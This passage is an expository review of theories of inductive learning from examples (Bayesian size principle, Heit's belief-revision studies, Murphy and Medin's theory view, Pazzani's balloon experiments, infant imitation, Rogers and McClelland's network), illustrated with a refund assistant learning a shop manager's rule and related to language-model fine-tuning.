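This is the *size principle*. If a teacher picks examples at random from everything a rule covers, and rule *h* covers |*h*| equally common things, then the probability of any particular *n* examples is

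$$P(D\mid h)=\left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}.$$

If there are ten times as many dogs as basset hounds, each basset hound given as an example of a new name favours the meaning "basset hound" over "dog" by 10 to 1, and three examples favour it by 1,000 to 1. Tenenbaum and colleagues compare a model of this kind with early findings from four-year-olds. Both the model and the children extended the name more selectively as the number of examples grew.

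The principle applies even to the ten thousand extra refunds for unopened, cheap, prompt returns that were earlier said to teach the assistant nothing. Those refunds rule out none of the 64 rules, but they can change the odds between them. Suppose the manager draws examples at random from the file of approved returns, and all eight kinds of request are equally common. "Approve only items with all three features" covers one kind and the resale rule covers four, so each of these refunds favours the strict rule by 4 to 1. Three of them favour it by 64 to 1.

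If the manager instead decides each request as it comes, the run of similar items reflects what customers happen to bring back, so the factor is 1. Tenenbaum and colleagues make the same qualification, citing unpublished experiments by Xu and Tenenbaum in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the examples were clearly not independent random samples.

The resale and price rules each cover four kinds of request, so the size principle doesn't separate them here. It would if the kinds were not equally common. If half of a shop's returns are unopened and three quarters are cheap, the price rule approves more of them, so each approval drawn at random that fits both rules favours the resale rule by 3 to 2. Whether an ambiguous case changes the odds therefore depends on how the teacher chose it. When a language model is fine-tuned, the training score rewards the probability of a reply given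 a request and doesn't depend on how probable the request was. This corresponds to the manager who decides requests as they come in, so the score gives no advantage to narrower rules.

### How people combine expectations with evidence

Heit (1995), in *Belief Revision in Models of Category Learning*, measured how quickly people give up an expectation. Forty-two students read short descriptions of people in an imaginary city. Each description paired two characteristics that the students would expect to go together, such as being shy and avoiding parties, or two that they would not, such as being shy and attending parties often. The expected pairing occurred 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, depending on the topic. The students estimated probabilities before they began and again after seeing 4, 8, 12 and 16 members of each category.

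In the Bayesian model that Heit tested, the estimate after *N* observations is

$$P_N=\frac{Np+Gq}{N+G},$$

where *p* is the proportion observed, *q* the proportion expected beforehand, and *G* the strength of the expectation, measured as a number of imaginary observations. The best fit had *q* = 0.72 and *G* of about 10. By this formula, a student who then met four shy people, all of them keen on parties, should still put the chance that the next one avoids parties at about 52%. After 16 such people it should be 28%.

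Heit summarised the answers with two measures. *Bias* is the difference between estimates for expected and unexpected pairings that had occurred equally often. *Sensitivity* is how closely the estimates tracked the observed proportions, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

| Members seen | Bias: students | Bias: Bayesian model | Bias: integration model | Sensitivity: students | Sensitivity: Bayesian model | Sensitivity: integration model |
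|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The Bayesian model correctly predicts that bias falls and sensitivity rises. But the students' bias fell faster than predicted, and by the end they were less sensitive to what they had seen than predicted. Changing *G* could not correct both errors, because a weaker expectation would have made the model even more sensitive.

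Heit's own *integration model* adds confusion in memory. It treats the prior as a set of remembered people, such as shy people the student has met elsewhere, and combines them with the people of City W. Some of the memories, old and new, count towards the wrong answer. Including this confusion roughly halved the model's typical error, from 0.050 to 0.026, with about five remembered people representing the prior. A simple neural network had an error of 0.036 because the influence of the initial expectations faded too quickly. The network adjusted by the same fraction after every observation, whereas in the Bayesian formula each new observation matters less than the one before.

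The students' expectations came from ordinary experience of shy people and joggers, not from an explanation. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people weigh expectations against evidence, but it doesn't show how much weight they would give a stated reason.

The influence of prior knowledge faded with experience in City W, but Heit and Bott (1999), in *Selecting Knowledge for Category Learning*, found a case where it grew. Their 77 participants studied descriptions of "Doe" and "Lee" buildings without being told what either word meant. Some features, such as candles, suggested that one category was churches, and others, such as fluorescent light, suggested that the other was office blocks. Neutral features, such as a nearby bus station, could have belonged to either. After the first round of study, participants were no better at classifying the church and office features than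 the neutral ones. From the second round on they were better, and they also improved on church and office features that had never appeared in the descriptions.

The participants seem to have used the first few buildings to work out which parts of their existing knowledge were relevant. This fits the Bayesian view if a learner can hold odds on theories as well as on rules. An assistant who has heard both that returns must be resalable and that inspecting cheap ones costs too much may start by treating the two purposes as equally likely. If the manager then approved one opened, cheap, late item, the odds would be 19 to 1 in favour of the second purpose. The assistant would therefore also favour the decision that purpose implies for opened, cheap, prompt items, which the manager has never demonstrated.

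### Calling a language model Bayesian

Researchers also apply the word "Bayesian" to language models, and they can mean more than one thing by it. The more precise claim concerns *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from demonstrations in the prompt while its weights stay fixed. Suppose that every document in the training text follows one rule *h* and gives a series of requests and decisions that obey it. After reading demonstrations *D*, the predictor with the lowest average error on such text would give decision *y* on a new request *x* the probability

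$$P(y\mid x,D)=\sum_h P(y\mid x,h)\,P(h\mid D).$$

The best possible predictor averages over the rules, weighting each by its posterior probability. The prior is the frequency of each rule in the training text. If documents that mention resale go on to follow the resale rule 19 times as often as the price rule, then a mention of resale in the prompt should produce prior odds of 19 to 1. This result holds however the predictor works internally, so a model need not store a list of rules and their odds. But it applies only to the best possible predictor. A real model approximates that predictor at best, and may do so poorly on prompts unlike anything in its training text.

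If the claim is right, the order of independent demonstrations should not matter. An explanation should multiply the odds by some factor, and each contrary demonstration should then divide them by the same amount as it would have without the explanation. On a graph of the logarithm of the odds against the number of contrary demonstrations, the lines for a model with the explanation and a model without it should be parallel. A flatter line for the model with the explanation would mean that the explanation also changed how much the model learned from each demonstration.

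For fine-tuning the claim is looser. Liu, Neubig and Xiong's point that midtraining acts through the starting weights makes it natural to call those weights a prior. There is an exact version. If developers subtract a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the new weights *θ* and the starting weights *θ₀*, training maximises

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P_\theta(y\mid x)-\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2,$$

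where *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The best weights are then the most probable ones under a bell-shaped prior centred on *θ₀*. But that is a prior over weights, and a small change in the weights might produce a large change in the rule. The procedure also ends with a single setting of the weights, whereas a Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every candidate.

Bayesian updating and fine-tuning also differ in whether order matters. A Bayesian learner reaches the same posterior whether the explanation comes before or after the demonstrations, so an explanation counts as "prior" as long as it is separate from them. Fine-tuning changes the weights step by step, and later steps may partly undo earlier ones, as in the network that forgot too quickly in Heit's comparison. If an explanation works better when a model learns it first, the Bayesian formula alone doesn't account for that.

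### Whether any result could count against it

Critics of the Bayesian view complain that a theorist can choose the prior after seeing the result. Suppose the assistant still refuses opened items after seeing one approved. The theorist can say that the explanation had made the odds 100 to 1. If the assistant had switched, the theorist could have said the odds were only 2 to 1.

Tenenbaum and colleagues accept part of this. They write that the Bayesian approach is not meant to be falsifiable in the way a specific model should be, and that researchers should judge it by whether it leads to models that explain a range of data. Kemp and Tenenbaum (2009) add that sensitivity to prior knowledge is an advantage in a model of inductive reasoning, because people with different background knowledge reason differently.

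The second reply is fair only if the theorist identifies the background knowledge without looking at the answers the model is supposed to predict. Studies that teach participants a food web in the laboratory meet this condition quite well. Heit's study meets it in part, because he took *q* from estimates the students made before they saw anyone from City W, but he chose *G* to fit their later answers. Even so, the Bayesian model failed in a consistent direction, so a specific model can be wrong. Heit says that a proper test of his 1998 model would collect people's beliefs about many familiar properties and use them to predict judgments about new ones.

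The refund case allows a similar test. If 95% of assistants who have heard the explanation would refuse the £12 item before seeing any demonstrations, and 50% would refuse a similar item after one contrary approval, those figures fix the prior odds and the error rate, leaving nothing to adjust. After a second approval, about 5% should refuse.

This test treats the share of assistants who give an answer as the probability they assign to it, which is open to dispute. Eberhardt and Danks argue that the evidence for Bayesian models of human learning largely depends on premises that conflict with the claim that people are Bayesian. On standard accounts of rationality, someone with odds of 19 to 1 should pick the better option every time, so assistants who shared those odds should all refuse. A 95% refusal rate would mean either that they weren't choosing rationally or that their priors differed.

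People with the same knowledge may also use it at one moment and not at another. In a study that Coley and colleagues report, musicians and composers judged arguments of the form "Bach and Beethoven use technique X, so Mozart does too". With at least 15 seconds to think, they rated arguments that were strong on grounds of general similarity at 4.18 out of 7 and weak ones at 3.53, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Under time pressure, other experts gave ratings of 4.24 and 3.02, a reliable difference, much as novices did. The groups had only 11 people each, but the result suggests that applying specialised knowledge takes effort. The usual defence of Bayesian models is that they describe the logic of an inference and not the mental steps, which is how Perfors et al. (2010) present the approach. That seems reasonable, but such models then cannot predict when learners will fail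 to use an explanation they have.

### Who supplies the list of rules

The calculation of odds compared two rules from a list of 256, which was built from three features that someone had already chosen. Bayes' theorem redistributes probability among the rules on the list, so a rule missing from it can never gain any.

In Tenenbaum and colleagues' account, a learner's theory determines the hypotheses that the learner considers. In one of their examples, a learner believes that risk factors cause diseases and diseases cause symptoms. When this learner notices that factory workers often have chest pain, the learner never considers a direct link between the two. The learner may suppose that factory work causes a disease already known to produce chest pain, or that a disease already linked to factories also causes chest pain. If neither works, the learner can propose a new disease. In *Bayesian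 Models of Inductive Generalization*, Sanjana and Tenenbaum give a method for constructing the set of hypotheses from data without needing labelled examples.

These replies show that nobody has to write out the candidate rules by hand. But the learner still needs a stock of terms, such as "disease" and "symptom", and principles for combining them, and these must also come from somewhere. The manager's remark about resale might raise the odds on a rule about seals, but only if the assistant already describes returned goods partly by their seals. Experiments in which people build new features as they learn suggest that learners don't always start with the features they need.

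## The view that a known purpose decides which features count

A returned kettle has a colour, a weight and a place on the counter, as well as the three features in the refund example, and a learner could describe it by any of them. *The development of features in children and adults* (2023) sets out two accounts of how people arrive at a usable description. In the first, people perceive features and then build concepts from them. In the second, their prior knowledge of the world affects which features they find in an example. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin made an influential case for the second account in 1985.

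### Why similarity is not enough

Murphy and Medin argued against the idea that we group things together because they are similar. The leading version of this idea in the late 1970s was *prototype theory*. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* describes it, a person who has seen many trees forms a summary of what trees are typically like that gives more weight to the most common properties. A new object counts as a tree if it shares enough of these weighted properties.

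This leaves open which properties go into the summary. Any two things share endless properties and differ in endless others, and counting the shared ones does little to show how similar the two things are. Suppose that any set of the eight kinds of refund request counts as a property, so that "cheap" is the set of the four cheap kinds and there are 256 properties in all. Any two different kinds then share exactly 64 properties, because a set that contains both can include or leave out each of the other six. By this count, the request with all three features is as similar to the request with none as it is to any other.

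Keeping to the three listed features helps, but the learner still has to weigh them. Suppose the assistant compares each new return with the manager's two demonstrations and adds up the weights of the features that match. The opened, cheap, late item matches the approved return on price, and the refused one on the seal and the date. The assistant should therefore approve it if

$$w_{\text{price}} > w_{\text{seal}} + w_{\text{date}}$$

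and refuse it if the right-hand side is larger. The demonstrations cannot supply these weights, because the two returns differ on all three features. According to Murphy and Medin, background theories do the weighing. An assistant who knows that the shop wants to resell its returns puts nearly all the weight on the seal, and only then does the £12 item look more like the refused one than the approved one.

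Murphy and Medin also asked what makes a category *coherent*, meaning that its members seem to belong together. Diamonds seem to form a natural group, as do otters, but the things on the left side of somebody's desk do not, even though they also share a property. A list of features can describe any of these groups, but it leaves out how the features explain one another. In the encyclopedia's example, a sports car's shape and engine contribute to its speed, the engine also explains the noise, and the speed and good looks explain the price. On this view, people's knowledge of such connections makes the category coherent.

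### The same examples under different descriptions

If Murphy and Medin are right, people who know different things should find different features in the same examples. Wisniewski and Medin tested this in 1994 by showing people the same children's drawings but giving them different information about the group of children who had made them. *The development of features in children and adults* reports that people interpreted the drawings as having different features depending on what they had heard.

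A drawing suits this test better than a refund request does, because it doesn't come with a list of features. A viewer looking for signs of imagination could read heavy shading as care over detail, while a viewer expecting signs of distress could read it as agitation. If the two viewers describe the same marks differently, they are learning from different examples, even though an experimenter would say they saw the same ones.

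Lin and Murphy (1997) similarly taught adults about unfamiliar tools, telling different groups that the same tools had different functions. Each function was connected to particular visible parts of the tool, so each group had a reason to care about different parts. *Effect of background knowledge on object categorization and generalization in preschool children* adapted the method for three- and four-year-olds. Even three-year-olds could connect a new idea about an object with what they saw of it. With new objects, however, the children relied more than adults did on how closely each one resembled the object they had learned about. Resemblance therefore seems to have some influence of its own, which knowledge can reduce but perhaps not remove.

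### Balloons and "alphas"

The most detailed evidence comes from the balloon experiments in Pazzani's *The Influence of Prior Knowledge on Concept Acquisition* (1990). Undergraduates looked through an album of photographs. Each page showed a balloon, which was small or large and yellow or purple, and an adult or five-year-old who was stretching it or dipping it in water. One group had to predict whether each page was an example of an "alpha". The other had to predict whether the balloon would be inflated when the person blew into it. The instructions were otherwise identical. After each guess, the student turned the page over to see the answer.

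Pazzani already knew from an earlier study what students believe about balloons. All 80 students asked said that stretching a balloon makes it easier to inflate, that adults can inflate one more easily than small children can, and that the colour makes no difference. This earlier evidence partly answers the objection that a theorist can invent suitable background knowledge after seeing the results.

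The table gives the average trial on which students made their last mistake, so a lower number means faster learning. The first two rows come from an experiment with 88 students and the third from one with 54.

| Rule behind the answers | Fits what students believe about balloons | "Alpha" group | "Inflate" group |
|---|---|---|---|
| small and yellow | no | 18.0 | 29.1 |
| adult or stretching | yes | 30.8 | 9.4 |
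| adult and stretching | yes | 13.8 | 8.9 |

In earlier experiments, people learned "and" rules faster than "or" rules. In the first two rows, the alpha group followed this pattern and the inflate group reversed it. Both groups saw the same photographs for each rule, so the mention of inflating must have caused the reversal.

The first row also suggests that knowledge can slow people down when it leads them to the wrong features. The evidence for this is weaker, because the two groups differed by 11.1 trials, just below the 11.8 that Pazzani's statistical test required. But Pazzani also describes an experiment by Nakamura (1985) with a similar result. Students sorted descriptions of flowers, and some of them heard a theory that one type of flower attracts birds that are active at night and cannot see colour. The theory reduced errors when the flowers were divided one way and increased them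 when they were divided another way. Pazzani suggests that the second division included more flowers that broke the theory, such as one that attracted night birds but bloomed only by day.

### What the students still had to learn

The last two rows of the table are the most useful for understanding how knowledge works. Students who learned "adult or stretching" and those who learned "adult and stretching" presumably had the same beliefs about balloons, and these beliefs helped both groups. If the beliefs had amounted to a proof, as in explanation-based learning, they could have entailed at most one of the two rules.

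We can count how much the beliefs contributed. Four yes-or-no features allow 65,536 rules. If only the person's age and action matter, 16 rules remain. If, in addition, being an adult and stretching the balloon can only help, there are six:

- every balloon inflates;
- no balloon inflates;
- adults succeed;
- stretched balloons inflate;
- either condition is enough;
- both conditions are necessary.

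Three well-chosen photographs can identify the rule. If a child inflates a stretched balloon, an adult inflates a dipped one and a child fails to inflate a dipped one, the only rule left is that either an adult or a stretched balloon is enough. A learner without these beliefs would need to see all 16 kinds of photograph.

The students took around nine trials, so they were not eliminating rules this efficiently. Still, the calculation shows how prior knowledge and examples could each contribute. The students knew which two features mattered and in which direction each should count, and they learned from the photographs how the two combined. This is close to Davies and Russell's determinations, except that the learner also knows the direction of each feature's effect.

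### Where the students looked

A Bayesian could explain everything in the table by saying that the word "inflate" raised the prior probability of some rules. On the view that purpose selects features, learners also take in less information about the other features. Pazzani tested this by hiding the features.

This time, 34 students read descriptions on a computer screen with the details left out, such as "a (size) (colour) balloon was (action) by a (age)". They could click on any blank to fill it in, but had to press an extra key to see a third or fourth detail. Colour made up a smaller share of the inflate group's requests than of the alpha group's. The difference didn't change reliably over the 20 descriptions, which suggests that it came from what the students already knew rather than what they learned along the way.

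In a pilot for this experiment, students in the inflate group asked about size more often than Pazzani expected. They explained that large balloons are easier to inflate, so Pazzani counted only colour as irrelevant in the main experiment. Nobody had mentioned that size affects inflation in the pilots with photographs, where the "small" balloon was nine inches across and looked medium-sized to one student who later saw it. Switching from pictures to words apparently led students to use a different belief, so it may be hard to predict which parts of a learner's knowledge an example will bring to mind.

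The clicks are the best evidence for this view, but a Bayesian can also explain them. Looking something up takes effort, so a learner who thinks colour is very unlikely to matter may reasonably not check it. Both accounts then make the same prediction about where the learner looks, but their predictions about what happens later can still differ, because a learner who skipped a feature has no record of it.

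### An ambiguous album

Pazzani's last experiment came closest to the refund problem. In the training photographs, every stretched balloon was yellow and every dipped balloon was purple. The stretched yellow balloons were the alphas, or the ones that inflated, so "stretched" and "yellow" fitted the answers equally well. After the students got six photographs in a row right, Pazzani tested them without feedback on photographs that reversed the pairing. These discriminating cases showed which rule each student had been using.

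| Group | Used the action only | Used the colour only | Used a combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Inflate" | 26 | 0 | 2 |
| "Alpha" | 13 | 8 | 7 |

These counts add up to 56, but the paper reports 54 students. The reported test statistic matches the counts, and a difference of two would hardly affect the result. One line of instructions led nearly everyone to interpret an ambiguous set of examples the same way.

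It is less clear that the students *learned* this rule from the album. All 80 students in the earlier survey already believed that stretching a balloon makes it easier to inflate, and someone with that belief would probably have picked the stretched balloons without seeing any training photographs. The experiment had no group that skipped the photographs, so it can't show whether the instructions changed what the students learned from the examples or supplied the answer by themselves. The comparison between "or" and "and" rules doesn't have this problem, because the students could not have worked out from their beliefs about balloons which of the two was correct.

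### A program with two beliefs

Pazzani built a computer model of the task, POSTHOC, which shows how a learner can combine incomplete knowledge with examples. The program has an *influence theory*, which lists factors that make an outcome easier but doesn't specify how to combine them. For the balloons, the list includes a strong person and a more elastic balloon, both of which make inflation easier. The program also has rules that stretching a balloon makes it more elastic and that adults are strong. POSTHOC keeps one rule at a time and changes it only after a mistake. When possible, it brings in a feature from the theory, and otherwise it guesses.

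In one run, Pazzani removed the belief about strength and trained the program on answers that followed the rule "adult or stretching".

1. A child stretches a small purple balloon and it inflates. The program knows about elasticity, so it adopts the rule that stretched balloons inflate.
2. An adult dips a large yellow balloon and it inflates. Nothing in the theory explains this. The program picks one feature of the example at random, which happens to be the dipping, and changes its rule to "stretched or dipped".
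3. A child dips a small yellow balloon and it does not inflate. The program restricts the part of the rule about dipping by requiring the opposite of some feature of this failure. It happens to choose the child's age, which gives "stretched, or dipped by an adult".

All the balloons in the album were either stretched or dipped, so this is equivalent to the correct rule.

Pazzani ran the program many times on the same rule with theories of different quality. With both correct beliefs, it made its last mistake on trial 3.9 on average. With only one of them, the average was 12.8, and with no theory it was 18.4. A theory with one correct belief and one false one, that yellow balloons are easier to inflate, still did better than no theory, at 15.1. A theory with two false beliefs averaged 20.1. A partly wrong explanation can evidently help, at least in a program that can abandon it. Pazzani could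 not check this result on people because everyone already has the same beliefs about balloons, so a test would first have to teach participants something new.

The model doesn't always match people. On the ambiguous album without a theory, it always learned "yellow and stretched", whereas 21 of the 28 students in the alpha group used a single feature. POSTHOC can also learn a rule that its theory doesn't support, but it never adds anything to the theory. After it learned that adults can inflate dipped balloons, its theory would still include nothing about adults at the start of the next task.

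### Infants, a lamp and a blanket

When the demonstration is an action, a learner has to decide which parts of it to copy. In a 1988 study by Meltzoff, 14-month-old infants watched an adult lean forward and switch on a light-box with her forehead. A week later, two-thirds of them did the same, although they could have used their hands.

In *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király argued that infants copy a new action like this only if it seems to them the most rational way available to reach the goal. They repeated the demonstration, varying only whether the adult's hands were free. For some infants, she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 9 of the 13 infants (69%) who had seen her hands free used their heads, compared with 3 of the 14 (21%) who had seen them occupied.

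The purpose, to turn on the light, was the same in both cases. The proposed explanation is that infants assume an adult whose hands are free must have some reason for using her head, so the method is worth copying. If she is holding a blanket, the reason is obvious and doesn't apply to an infant whose hands are free. Infants would therefore treat the use of the head as part of the lesson in the first case and as incidental in the second.

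All the infants in both groups also touched the box with their hands at some point. The researchers attributed this to a more automatic process, in which seeing the light come on at a touch reminds an infant of the usual way of touching things.

Other researchers doubt that infants reason about the adult's situation. In *Rethinking 'rational imitation' in 14-month-old infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) proposed that the blanket distracted them. In one condition, the infants had five minutes to get used to the blanket before they saw the adult use her head. About 70% then copied her, whether or not her hands were free, according to a Max Planck Society press release. Moritz Daum, one of the researchers, pointed out that infants who were reasoning about the blanket should, if anything, have copied her less after a longer look at it.

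A third explanation, *motor resonance*, is that watching an action activates plans in the infant's own repertoire of movements. Infants would then copy what they can match to something they already do, without judging whether it makes sense. *Rationality or Resonance?* (Sperotto, 2012) contrasts this account with rational imitation and attributes it to Paulus and colleagues, including Bekkering, who co-wrote the original study.

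The familiarisation result is hard to explain on the rational account. Five minutes with the blanket might have taught the infants that the adult could have put it down, in which case her hands weren't occupied, but that is a new assumption and would need its own test. The original comparison also involved only 27 infants. It seems safest not to base the case for this view on studies of 14-month-olds. The studies with adults don't depend on those results, and the distraction and resonance explanations concern infants' attention and movements, which have little to do with how a student reads a page about balloons.

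### Describing and redescribing

On this view, the demonstrations *D* depend on what the learner knows, whereas the Bayesian calculation of the refund odds took them as fixed.

Suppose an assistant has heard about resale and so records only whether each returned item is still sealed. The manager refuses an opened, expensive, late item and later approves an opened, cheap, late one. An assistant who had recorded all three features would see that price could explain the difference, and would begin to shift from the resale rule towards the price rule. The first assistant's notes show only that one opened item was refused and another approved. No rule about seals fits both decisions, and nothing in the notes could suggest a better rule. The assistant may decide that the manager made a mistake, or start recording other features, but cannot recover the prices of the earlier returns.

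Contrary demonstrations might therefore have little effect at first and a larger effect once the learner starts looking at other features, whereas the Bayesian formula predicts equal effects. Pazzani's hidden-feature experiment could not show this difference clearly because the computer displayed all the details after every wrong answer.

Flann and Dietterich's chess program also redescribed its examples before comparing them, but the examples could not change the theory it used to redescribe them. On the theory view of concepts, they can. If the manager approves the return of an opened but plainly unused toaster and remarks that it will go back on the shelf, the assistant can keep the resale rule and revise its idea of what makes something resalable, from an intact seal to a lack of wear. Earlier returns then need new descriptions too. An opened box that counted as a clear refusal might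 now be undecided, because the decision depends on whether anyone had used the contents.

This makes contrary evidence hard to interpret. An observer who equates the resale rule with the seal would see the toaster's approval as evidence against the rule. To the assistant, the approval confirms the purpose and corrects a belief about toasters. A learner who can always revise the background belief may keep an explanation despite many apparent counterexamples. That could be reasonable, or the learner could be refusing to admit that the manager cares about price. New cases would show which it is, because a belief about wear, unlike an excuse invented for one toaster, can be used to predict them.

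Direct evidence that people revise their theories in this way comes mainly from studies of how children's ideas change over years. The psychologist Susan Carey found that what children know about the body changes greatly between the ages of four and eleven. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of her work, the youngest children saw eating and breathing mainly as things that people do, and explained them by people's needs, desires and conventions. Findings like these show that theories change as children learn more, but not how many examples it takes to change a theory or which part of it a learner will give up first.

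### Several problems under one name

In 1999 the philosopher Eric Margolis argued that Murphy and Medin had used the word "coherence" for several different problems. He separated four of them, and the refund example has a version of each.

- What makes a concept useful and informative? The assistant might ask whether it is worth having a category of "resalable goods" at all.
- What makes a concept refer to the things it refers to? An assistant with false beliefs about how kettles work can still be thinking about kettles.
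- What makes a set of objects a single category? The approved returns belong together because of the shop's policy, whatever the assistant believes about them.
- What makes concepts combine in one way rather than another? "Kettle return" means the return of a kettle, and "late return" does not mean the return of a late.

In each case, Margolis argues, either the problem has no general solution or comparing concepts to theories does little to solve it.

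The criticism is strong against the claim that theories are what make a category coherent, but weaker against the claim about learning. Pazzani measured how many photographs students needed and which details they asked to see, and neither result depends on an account of what makes "balloon" refer to balloons. The encyclopedia similarly distinguishes the claim that some of our concepts figure in our theories, which hardly anyone disputes, from two more ambitious claims: that a concept gets its identity from its role in a theory, and that a concept is a small theory. The experiments don't discriminate between these two ambitious claims, and someone who rejects both can still accept that a known purpose directs a learner's attention.

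Margolis's third question is still a useful warning, because an explanation can make the approved returns seem to belong together even if the manager chose them for another reason.

### How much theory it takes

The other common complaint is that nobody has said what a theory is. If any piece of knowledge counts as a theory, then "theories affect learning" means only that what we know affects what we learn, which few people would deny. Frank Keil, who helped develop the theory view, said the most important problem for future research was what makes theories special.

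According to the encyclopedia, Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff set three kinds of condition for a theory in 1997. Its structure must be abstract, coherent and mostly causal, and must commit the learner to the existence of the things it mentions. It must make predictions, explain events and reinterpret evidence, including by affecting which facts seem relevant. It must also change, as a scientific theory does, when counterexamples build up that the learner can no longer dismiss as noise or account for with ad hoc fixes.

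These conditions make the claim more definite but harder to support with the experiments above. The students' beliefs about balloons meet some of the conditions, since they are causal, yield predictions, and involve strength and elasticity, which are not visible in the photographs. However, Pazzani's results don't show whether the students revised those beliefs, and POSTHOC reproduced the order of difficulty in the first balloon experiment with an unchanging theory made up of a few beliefs about what makes something easier. Such beliefs also needn't be easy to put into words. When Pazzani asked students to report their current rule as they went along, very few completed the task, and the rules they reported did not always agree with their next prediction.

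Even less prior knowledge may be enough. Kaplan and Murphy (2000), in *Category Learning With Minimal Prior Knowledge*, gave people categories in which only one of the six features of each example was related to anything they already knew. The other five had to be learned by rote. In five experiments, this single feature was enough to help people learn the categories. One familiar feature is much less than a body of causal laws, and a learner might use it without reasoning about causes. Keil himself thought that theories develop partly from associations, and that people fall back on association when their theories can't explain something.

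## The view that association is enough

In 1991, Keil doubted that a theory could develop from associations alone. He knew of no persuasive account in any field of how coherent explanations could arise from a tally of which features occur together. The psychologist Linda Smith responds with several lines of research in *Emerging Ideas About Categories*. The most comprehensive is the neural network that Rogers and McClelland (2007) describe in *Précis of Semantic Cognition*.

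If association is enough, an assistant who refuses the opened £12 item may never have reasoned about resale. They could make the same decision after long experience of seeing refunds go with sealed boxes and full prices.

### A network that completes statements

The network learns facts about eight plants and animals, including a pine, a rose, a canary and a salmon. Each has its own input unit, and four more input units stand for the relations "is a", "is", "can" and "has". The output units stand for properties such as "fly", "roots" and "yellow". If the researchers switch on "canary" and "can", the correct outputs are "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing".

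Two layers of units lie in between. The *representation layer* receives input only from the items. The *hidden layer* combines its activity with the relation and passes the result to the outputs. Each unit *j* multiplies the activity *a* of every unit *i* that feeds it by the weight *w* of the connection, adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1:

$$a_j=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i w_{ij}a_i}}$$

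Training repeats four steps:

1. The researchers present an item and a relation, and activity spreads to the outputs.
2. They compare the outputs with the correct ones to get an error, *E*.
3. A procedure called *backpropagation* calculates how a small change in each weight would affect *E*.
4. Every weight moves slightly in the direction that reduces *E*.

In the input, a canary was no more similar to a robin than to a rose. The weights started small and random, so all eight items at first produced almost the same pattern in the representation layer. After 100 epochs, or rounds of training, the plants had separated from the animals, and by 150 epochs, the trees had separated from the flowers.

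### Why some properties are easier to learn

Suppose the four animals still share one pattern. When the network trains on "the canary can move", the weights from that pattern to "move" increase. The robin, the sunfish and the salmon can also move, so training on them increases the same weights further. Training on "the canary can sing" increases the weights to "sing", but training on the other three animals then reverses the change. Properties that occur together across many items therefore reinforce one another's effects, while the effects of isolated properties tend to cancel out. Rogers and McClelland call such co-occurrence *coherent covariation*.

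What the network has already learned also controls which errors can change its representations. If we leave out the hidden layer for simplicity, the error signal that reaches a representation unit with activity *r* is

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial r}=\sum_k \delta_k w_k,$$

where *δₖ* is the error signal at property *k* and *wₖ* is the weight from the unit to that property. While the weight to "sing" is close to zero, mistakes about singing barely affect how the network represents a canary. Mistakes about moving have a larger effect once the weight to "move" has grown. The network thus separates animals from plants early, and the separation makes it easier to learn whatever else distinguishes them.

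Rogers and McClelland checked that this did not happen just because some properties were more common than others. They invented 16 items with six properties each, and gave every property to four items. Half of the properties always occurred in the same sets of three, and the others were scattered. The network learned the clustered properties much sooner and grouped the items by them. This result is their answer to Murphy and Medin's objection that similarity cannot explain which features matter.

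### One new fact about a maple

Another of their simulations resembles the problem of learning from demonstrations. They trained a version of the network on 21 plants and animals, then taught it one fact about the maple using the made-up word "queem". That fact fits many rules. Perhaps only maples queem, or all trees do, or all plants do.

After 500 epochs of ordinary training, the network extended the new property to all the plants. After 2,500 epochs, how far it extended the property depended on the relation. It extended *can* queem from the maple to every other plant, *has* queem only to the other trees, and *is* queem unevenly among the plants and to a few other things that looked similar.

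The researchers changed only the weights leading into the new "queem" unit, so the difference came from earlier training. In the facts the network had learned, all plants had the same ability, growing, but trees and flowers had different parts. Nobody had supplied a reason why abilities should extend further than parts. Evidently, earlier learning can determine, without any explanation, which rule a learner takes from one demonstration.

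It doesn't follow that people learn this way. Rogers and McClelland chose the facts in the training set and did not try to match children's answers in detail. They wanted to show that the general kinds of change Carey had attributed to new theories can also happen in a network that has no theories.

### Other findings that seemed to need a theory

A learner that keeps a rule despite counterexamples is not necessarily relying on an explanation. When researchers showed children a photograph of an echidna, some said that it could move "because it has feet", although they agreed that they could see no feet. A theory of movement may have overruled the evidence, but the network made a similar mistake. Pines had no leaves in its training set, yet after 150 corrections its output was still that they did, because the pine was like the other trees in most other ways.

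The network also gave different weight to the same feature in different categories. In a 1991 study by Macario, children who thought some new objects were food generalised by colour, and those who thought they were toys generalised by shape. Rogers and McClelland trained the network on facts in which size distinguished trees from flowers and brightness distinguished birds from fish. It then grouped new objects by size if they had roots and by brightness if they had skin. The view that purpose selects features explains in a similar way why an assistant who hears about resale looks at the seal, but it attributes this to the assistant's knowledge of shops.

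They also produced something like a change of theory. In this version, training always included an item's appearance but included its other properties only in particular contexts. The network first grouped the yellow things together, including a sunfish, a daisy and a canary. Later it regrouped everything into plants and animals, even though the training had not changed.

The account covers causes less completely. Keil told children about a raccoon that ended up looking like a skunk. Older children tended to call it a skunk if an early injection had made it grow up that way, but not if it was wearing a costume. Rogers and McClelland suggest that a network with a memory for earlier events could learn this distinction from experience with costumes and from remarks such as "that's only your friend Sally dressed up". They did not build such a network, but they cite a simpler one that learned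 to keep track of an object hidden behind a screen.

### Learned attention

Smith, Colunga and Yoshida (2010), in *Knowledge as Process*, argue that children learn which cues predict useful information, and that these cues then direct their attention automatically. A child who has learned many names for solid objects will look at the shape of the next one without needing a belief about how names work.

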